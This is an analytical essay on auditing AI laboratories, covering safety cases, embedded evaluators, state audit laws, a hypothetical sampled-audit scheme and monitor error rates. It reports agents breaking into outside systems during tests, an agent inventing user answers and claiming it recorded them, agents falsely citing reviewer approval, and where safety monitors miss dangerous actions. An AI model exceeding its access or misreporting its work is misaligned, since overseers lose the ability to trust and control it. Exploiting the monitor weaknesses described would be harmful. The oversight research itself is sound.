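A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case covers how training discourages misbehaviour, how monitors would catch it and how the sandbox contains the model. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case.

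This is a form of prior approval, and it is stricter than a university review board's majority vote because a single veto is enough to block approval. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model, whereas a review board must include an outside member. The leaders at OpenAI may well be conscientious, but they also know what a delay would cost the company.

OpenAI's guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alarm but let the cybersecurity test continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face measured models' abilities rather than training them, so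 a rule about training runs might not have required a safety case for it.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

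In August, OpenAI came closest to approving experiments one at a time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it had paused research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. The tighter security caused significant costs and delays. The expanded monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

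The American government has issued similar but non-binding advice. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. The agencies advise developers to start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also advise developers to confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after an incident. Because the advice covers evaluations as well as training, it would have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its test on 7 July, but it still leaves that decision to the developer's own executives.

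The government examines some models before release. President Trump signed an executive order in June that sets a 30-day review window, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The programme is officially voluntary, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that it works as compulsory licensing, with requirements that nobody knows. The government's review comes after the company has trained and tested the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

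### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The two companies have since interpreted the pledge very differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had received office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions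 in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

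OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November, and each has a narrower task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
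- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo, an outside assessor, may speak to, and in many cases it approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits essential to the agreement.

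The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They will study models, tests and monitors. If staff run an experiment without a safeguard that company policy requires, Apollo or METR might come across it, but nobody is assigned to look for it. None of the reported terms at either company lets an evaluator stop a run.

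### Yearly audits and possible fines

Illinois will require audits that mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

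Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of models, and then hire an auditor to check that it complies. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft says a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access to records, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

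Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is a real change, but the auditor checks the company against promises the company wrote. If a framework says staff "may" check a test machine for an internet connection, a team that never checks still complies. FDA inspectors have the same problem with vague trial protocols.

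The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, earns about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for a first violation and just over two days' revenue for a later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Fear of an embarrassing report will probably deter developers more than the fines will, as it did village heads in Indonesia who faced re-election.

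The incident reports that Illinois requires could reveal problems sooner than the audits. From 2027, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the break-in at the Medicare portal. A 72-hour rule would have required an earlier report if the break-in had met the law's definition of a critical incident, but that report would have gone to Illinois officials rather than the Australian government.

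The European Union has stronger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission chooses the experts, a developer can't pick a lenient one.

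However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and most of the 2026 break-ins happened during that period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with European and Californian rules, mainly covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model might evade oversight.

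California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors who break the registry's rules can lose their place on it, and the state can refer their cases to the attorney general, according to a summary CalMatters published before the signing.

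A registry of auditors does not require any company to be audited. Under the July 2025 version of AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, auditors had to register only for audits that another state law required. California's frontier AI law has no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement. If the final text of AB 1405 kept that limit on registration, evaluators a company voluntarily invites in would not have to register for that work.

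The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, provides for four layers of control: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no legal duty. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can decide what its auditor reads. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitment under the Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

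### Who looks at a single experiment

Most of these arrangements examine a company's policies, its controls or a released model. OpenAI's safety cases and METR's work at OpenAI cover individual training runs, but only the largest or most advanced ones. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably look into smaller experiments if it had time.

As the companies, lawyers and news reports describe them, none of these arrangements involves a random sample of all of a laboratory's internal experiments. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest, since METR can sample transcripts from one very large run. It could use a random sample of those to estimate how often the model misbehaved in that run, but not to learn about an agent that another team had sent to research medical spending. To sample across the laboratory, METR would need a list of experiments, and no law or published commitment requires a company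 to keep one for auditors.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes something like such a list, though only for the largest runs. It suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners about a frontier training run before it begins, including the expected dates, the amount of computing, a description of the data, the expected capabilities and risks, and the plan for monitoring. This is close to the one-page registration form that HHS suggested for surveys.

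No arrangement is reported to have a specific penalty for misclassifying an experiment, although classification now matters under the companies' rules. OpenAI requires safety cases for "frontier" runs, and in August it required live monitoring of training and of evaluations with tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that describes its run as routine, or its model as slightly weaker, avoids a dissent, a possible veto and live monitoring. OpenAI holds the leader of a training run responsible for its safety case and considers this in performance reviews, but that doesn't help if nobody realises that the run needed one.

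Shared definitions would make misclassification easier to prove. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has not said where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. Until it does, a developer and an auditor could disagree about a borderline model, much as researchers and review boards disagree about minimal risk.

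### Do the evaluators see enough?

METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across a company's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that the work it agreed to is narrower. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She wants evaluators to interview employees because employees can point out what the evaluators have overlooked.

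OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair excuse for a first attempt, but Anthropic had agreed to much wider access a month earlier. Security can't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic also has secrets to protect.

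Employees may be reluctant to talk even where the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would deprive an evaluator of some of the best tips about which experiments to examine.

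Another critic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time trying to keep up with internal documents, and he dismisses the usual result of such audits as "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have the team than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the oversight that people had been asking for.

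Krell's criticism is strongest if the team reads whatever it happens to reach. Six people could estimate how common violations are by reading a random sample of transcripts, but only if they recognised the violations they saw. Hiring more evaluators would not ensure this when many AI agents work together. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, admitted afterwards that researchers lack good ways to understand what the agents are doing in such cases.

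### Who can afford to be independent

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators argued that nobody should be embedded in a company with which they also have major commercial dealings. Accenture might do honest work, but if it displeases Anthropic, it could lose joint business as well as the audit fee. The factory auditors in Gujarat became more honest when a central fund paid them and someone repeated their measurements.

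Anthropic's conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models include financial and operational independence. Non-profit groups such as METR meet these conditions better, and Anthropic expects non-profits to use their own money. That removes the fee, but the groups then depend on donors, whose funding limits how many evaluators they can afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable business model, according to the copy of CNBC's report in Formosa Deportiva.

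A government could pay for assessments or do them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one developer's plan for private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also argues that developers should be liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, because liability would attach consequences to breaches of their other duties. But the government would need qualified staff. Hyperdimensional complained in June that the federal centre for AI standards lacked technical experts and that most of its employees were reportedly under a stop-work order.

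The Gujarat model would be hard to copy exactly. A common fund could collect money from all five laboratories, but there would be few qualified groups to assign at random. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it checked one company's audit, it might be reviewing its own methods.

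## A sampled-audit scheme for an AI laboratory, with numbers

An imaginary laboratory keeps a list of its experiments for auditors. It runs 20,000 experiments a year, and its researchers register 18,000 as low risk, 1,900 as medium and 100 as high.

An experiment's risk category depends on what the agent can reach and which safeguards are off, because the research topic did not indicate the risk in the Medicare case. In a low-risk experiment, the agent cannot reach the internet or other teams' systems. In a medium-risk one, it can reach a short list of outside sites with every safeguard on. High-risk experiments include any that combine open internet access with missing safeguards, and all tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking.

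The 100 high-risk experiments need approval before they start, because they could do irreparable harm. The others start as soon as the researcher files a notice. Medium-risk experiments also need a live monitor that can stop them, and auditors later review one in ten of them. The laboratory therefore requires prior approval for one experiment in 200 and relies on audits for most of the rest, whereas clinical trials were audited in addition to being approved.

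### Why people can't approve everything

Approving 20,000 plans a year means about 80 every working day. If each takes two hours, the laboratory needs roughly 24 full-time reviewers, which a rich company could afford. But reviewers can learn little from a plan about what the agents will do, and the agents take far too many actions for people to approve one by one. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on its most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from August. If each approval took ten seconds, approving a billion decisions in a month would take about 17,000 people.

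People also make worse approval decisions when they have to make many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it ran commands. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

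Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so careful engineers might do better. But the company's usage data also suggest that people approve by habit. Users accept 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but the difference is a reason to have reviewers check 100 whole plans instead of millions of commands.

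### What each log must hold

An auditor needs six kinds of entry. Most of them can be compared with a record that the researcher did not write.

| Entry | What it records | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question under study and the risk category claimed | The registration notice |
| Model | The exact version, and every safeguard that was off | The computing cluster's record of what it loaded |
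| Tools and network access | Every tool the agent could use, and the result of trying to open an outside website before the start | Firewall records |
| Data | The files the agent could read and those it did read | Storage records |
| Changes to the plan | What changed, when, who decided and why | Earlier versions of the plan and code |
| Stop events | Every alarm or pause, who saw it, and why the experiment stopped or continued | The alarm system's records |

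The last entry should include alarms that did not stop the experiment, such as the one at OpenAI on 27 June. An auditor can judge a decision to continue only if the log records who made it and why.

The log also needs the full transcript. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool output, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It misses less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in custom-built or local setups. The gap is small, but an unusual setup is probably more likely than a standard one to have an unnoticed fault. The imaginary laboratory treats an experiment without a transcript as a violation.

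Auditors need the transcript because an agent's own summary can be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, includes a case in which an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. The agent made up answers, wrote them into a file as the user's decisions and told the user that it had recorded them. An auditor who read only the file would have thought that the agent had carefully consulted the user. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

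### Who keeps the log

The laboratory's security team keeps the logs on machines that neither the researchers nor the agents can write to. The computing cluster makes most entries automatically. Researchers supply only the purpose and the reasons for changes or for continuing after an alarm, and they correct a mistake by adding a new entry. The cluster blocks any job without a registration number. A laboratory that controls the computers can block most unregistered experiments, whereas a hospital can't easily stop a doctor from starting an unregistered study.

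Somebody on the security team could still alter a log. To make this detectable, the system gives each entry a fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It computes each fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so anyone who rewrites an entry from March must also replace every later fingerprint. Once a day, the laboratory sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor. If somebody later changes or deletes an old entry, or adds a backdated one, the recomputed fingerprints will no longer match the auditor's copies, and the first mismatch will show which day's entries to examine.

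The chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or altered before that day's fingerprint left the building. The comparisons in the table have to catch such entries.

Outsiders can store the fingerprints without reading any secrets, which should make a company more willing to cooperate. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, based on the company's internal data. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the system fingerprints each part of an entry separately, the laboratory can withhold a model's design and still let an outsider confirm that nobody has changed the rest.

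### Auditing 600 of the 18,000

The auditors choose 600 low-risk experiments at random, one in 30. If each audit takes a day, this is a year's work for about three people. The auditors draw about twelve experiments a week, so each one waits days for its audit instead of months.

Suppose that 1% of the low-risk experiments, or 180, belong in a higher category. The audit would include six of them on average. If the auditors recognise all six, they would estimate that 180 experiments were misclassified, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 390. This is precise enough to distinguish a laboratory that makes a few mistakes from one where the categories are meaningless.

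A sample of this size is very weak against a rare danger. If only three of the 18,000 experiments are dangerous, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − (29/30)³ ≈ 10%

To raise it to 95%, the auditors would have to examine more than 11,000 experiments. They can't count on the three having a common cause, such as the faulty test environment that Irregular supplied to four developers. If the three do have one, the odds improve, because one discovery would lead to the others.

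Even if auditors found no violations in a year, up to about 0.5% of the experiments classed as low-risk, or 90, could still be in the wrong category, at 95% confidence. If auditors recognise only four violations in five, the figure rises to about 110. Several of those experiments could be dangerous, and the laboratory could still truthfully announce that its auditors had found nothing wrong.

### How large the penalty must be

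Suppose a researcher saves ten days by filing a high-risk experiment as low risk, and an audit detects 80% of violations. If the laboratory audits one experiment in 30, the researcher has a 2.7% chance of being caught. To deter someone who simply weighs gain against loss, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than 375 days. A researcher barred from running experiments for a year will probably leave for a competitor, so a penalty of that size is hard to enforce.

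More audits would help. The laboratory can audit a quarter of the experiments that look suspect, though not a quarter of all experiments. Suppose software marks 400 low-risk experiments as suspect, and the auditors examine 100 of these at random in addition to the 600. If a cheat's experiment is sure to be marked, a penalty of just over 50 days is enough. If it has an even chance of looking harmless, the cheat's overall risk of an audit is about 14%, and the penalty has to exceed 88 days. The harder the software is to fool, the more the laboratory can reduce its penalties.

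Klitzman and Appelbaum's mild sanction, a return to prior approval, works better here than in a hospital. An AI researcher may run 40 experiments a year, and waiting ten days for approval of each would add up to 400 days. The actual delay is shorter, because someone who submits five plans together waits for all five at once.

### Mistakes, concealment and confession

Since many misclassifications will probably be honest misreadings of the form, the laboratory could grade its responses like this:

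| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A researcher reports an honest mistake before an audit | The laboratory corrects the category and imposes no penalty |
| An audit finds an honest mistake | A colleague checks the category of the researcher's next ten experiments |
| The researcher repeats the mistake after a warning | Six months of prior approval for all of that person's experiments |
| The researcher files a false notice, hides an alarm or tampers with a log | A ban on experiments for three months to a year, or dismissal |

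The log helps auditors tell an honest mistake from concealment. If a supplier left an internet connection open without telling anyone, the researcher made an honest mistake. If the researcher promised no internet access in the notice, then asked for the firewall to be opened the next morning without changing the notice, that looks like concealment. The researcher should still get a chance to explain, since people forget to update forms.

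The penalty for confessing has to be small. With a penalty of 375 days and a 2.7% chance of being caught, a researcher who stays silent about an old violation loses ten days on average. Anyone who would lose more than that by confessing has a reason to stay silent. But if confessing carried no penalty, a researcher could save ten days by cheating and then confess. The penalty for a deliberate cheat who confesses could therefore be the ten days saved and little more. Most people would probably prefer that to a small risk of losing a year.

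Harsher penalties also make vague logs more tempting. Suppose an auditor recognises 80% of violations in a candid log but only 40% in a vague one. With a penalty of 375 days, vagueness cuts a cheat's expected loss from ten days to five. If the penalty is dismissal, and the researcher values the job as highly as 3,000 days of work, vagueness cuts the expected loss from 80 days to 40. Hiding the facts then saves the cheat 40 days instead of five.

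Innocent researchers may also put as little as possible in writing, for fear of being wrongly accused. If auditors wrongly accuse 1% of the people whose experiments were in the right category, the 600 audits will produce about six false accusations and about five correct ones. The laboratory should have a second auditor confirm any finding that leads to more than a warning. It should also count a missing entry as a violation, so that leaving the log empty is never the safest choice.

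### Software that reads every log

Software can read all 18,000 logs, and frontier developers already use it on a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes two monitors at Anthropic. One checks every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it happens, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. The other reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. These go to further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

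Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. It must therefore read between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see at most one in a million of them. We cannot tell from these figures how many bad transcripts the monitor failed to flag.

In about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions and sent roughly 1,000 to people, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same things they do.

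The best published error rates are for the classifier in Anthropic's coding tool, which judges single actions instead of whole logs. The share of dangerous actions it missed depended heavily on the test.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
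| 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks | 81% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, which are the most important ones for an audit to find. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

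The 81% figure needs more caution. It comes from an outside test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in which another AI model labelled the actions and people checked its work. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because the tool automatically allows certain kinds. For the actions that did reach it, the classifier's miss rate was still 70%. The test was meant to be hard, but a researcher trying to disguise an experiment will also make the log ambiguous.

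Longer logs are more likely to contain a false alarm. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but if its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless logs with 100 actions and in 98% of those with 1,000. The laboratory would need a second check to reduce the flags to a number that people can read, and that check may discard some true ones. Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

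Software can also flag a problem that nobody acts on. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate reported none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI model that scored them noted a possible fault in 125. It filed nearly all the notes about wrong carts and mishandled confirmations under "brand voice", because its form had no suitable category. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, since its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests. A laboratory can find this kind of fault with little effort by planting a few bad logs and checking whether an alarm reaches a person.

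Other evaluations are more favourable. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that people checked 150 randomly chosen assessments by an AI judge and found 89.3% of them accurate. However, accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 1% of experiments are in the wrong category, software that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

### Measuring what the software misses

If the laboratory knew the software's error rates, it could correct for them. A standard formula gives

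true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the software flags 120 of the 18,000 low-risk experiments as misclassified, and its false-alarm rate on correctly classified experiments is 0.2%. If it detects 83% of violations, as in Anthropic's test of real cases, the true number of misclassified experiments is about 100. If it detects 19%, as in the ambiguous test, the true number is about 450. If the software flags nothing, as the gate did in Zhang and colleagues' study, no correction can recover the true number.

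An AI judge's error rates on one set of agents may not hold for the next. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of three AI judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left one agent's score off by almost 25 percentage points on average. A random human audit reduced the largest bias for any agent to below 0.3 points. They recommend the audit as the default whenever there is money for it.

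Their method uses the software's verdict on every experiment and the audits to correct it. In the imaginary laboratory, each experiment in the random sample stands for 30. Suppose that the auditors find one false alarm among the experiments the software had flagged, and three violations among those it had passed. The estimate is then

120 − (1 × 30) + (3 × 30) = 180

The result could still be off by 100 or more in either direction, but it is unbiased as long as the auditors judge correctly, however inaccurate the software is. Auditors should reach their verdict before they see the software's, or they may just agree with it. This calculation excludes the extra audits of suspect experiments, because those experiments were more likely to be selected.

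The laboratory also has to decide in advance how many audits to do. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an evaluator recalculated an ordinary 95% range after every result, up to 3,000 times. The range contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. An audit office that checks its figures every week and stops when they look good will mislead itself in the same way, unless it uses wider ranges designed for repeated checking.

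Six hundred audits give a much less precise estimate of the software's miss rate than of the total number of violations. With six violations in the sample, two of which the software missed, the miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. Combining several years of audits would narrow the range only if the agents and the software stayed much the same, which is unlikely in a laboratory that keeps replacing its models. The auditors would do better to spend extra days on long logs that the software passed, while still giving every experiment some chance of being audited.

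## Whether checking afterwards is enough when harm is irreversible

The imaginary laboratory required approval for its 100 high-risk experiments because they could do irreparable harm. Economists have studied since the 1970s when to act before harm instead of after it, though they mostly had factories, drivers and forests in mind. Their theory is useful here because most research auditors examined work that somebody had already approved, so their audits can't show whether checking afterwards is enough.

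### When the threat of paying is too weak

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways of making people careful. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Under regulation, the state sets safety rules that apply whether or not anything goes wrong. The choice depends on whether the regulator or the injurer knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

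Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already put most of this into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. But if the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

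The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A company with assets of $200 million would save only $1 million in expected payments and would skip it. A company that could pay the full billion but expected a lawsuit only one time in five would also save only $1 million and skip it.

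*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if those who cause harm are sued only with probability q, courts can correct for the missing lawsuits by multiplying damages by 1/q. A company that causes $1 billion in harm and has a one-in-five chance of being sued would then owe $5 billion if it is sued. This works only if the company has $5 billion.

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator in the 1983 model doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability makes the dangerous ones take more care, at least until the harm exceeds their assets. Shavell therefore finds that it usually works best to combine a minimum standard beforehand with liability afterwards. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone. But if companies have too few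 assets or rarely face lawsuits, liability adds nothing to regulation.

He also considers a regulator who has information about the risk that companies lack. Companies that underestimate the danger will then take even less care. An AI regulator could have such information if it received incident reports from several laboratories and recognised a fault they all shared.

Unlike a lawsuit, an audit allows an auditor to penalise a violation that hurt nobody, and to base the penalty on the expected harm instead of the actual harm. If a violation carries a 1% chance of a $1 million injury, the expected harm is $10,000. With a 4% chance of being caught, as in the earlier example, a penalty of $250,000 makes the offender's expected penalty equal to the expected harm. Many employers could pay that even if they couldn't pay for the injury. But to set the penalty, someone first has to estimate the probability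 and cost of the injury.

### The value of waiting

Shavell's model assigns every harm a monetary value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined decisions that can't be reversed. Henry's example is a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road if they learn that the forests matter little, but once they build it, they can't bring the forests back if they learn that the forests mattered a lot. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

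Suppose a laboratory could start an experiment today and gain $10 million, with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of permanent damage. Starting today gains $5 million on average, which is better than never running the experiment. The laboratory could instead wait three months, at a cost of $1 million, for a test that will show whether the experiment is harmful. It would then go ahead 99% of the time, and its average gain would be $8.9 million.

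Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Without the new test, waiting would cost the laboratory $1 million and bring no benefit. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Research is often different, because people run experiments to learn things they can't learn by waiting. A three-week wait for a committee has little value unless somebody uses the time to test the equipment.

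Delay can also do permanent harm. By one estimate, patients died because of delays to the ISIS-2 heart-attack trial, and their deaths are as irreversible as those of subjects in a careless study. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theoretical case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The case is clearest for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start an experiment.

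### When audits can stand alone

These theories suggest four conditions under which an overseer could rely on audits without prior approval.

Auditing afterwards can be enough only if the possible harm is limited, because a penalty can't exceed the offender's assets, however large the loss, and an audit can't repair the damage. Limited harm can still be irreversible. For example, a small drug study might kill one of its subjects but not thousands of strangers. The economics doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable, which is a moral judgement.

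Somebody must also find the harm before it spreads. A badly written questionnaire that upsets two people a day will have upset 20 if an auditor notices after ten days. If the number of computers infected by a malicious program doubles every day, one infection becomes more than 1,000 in the same time.

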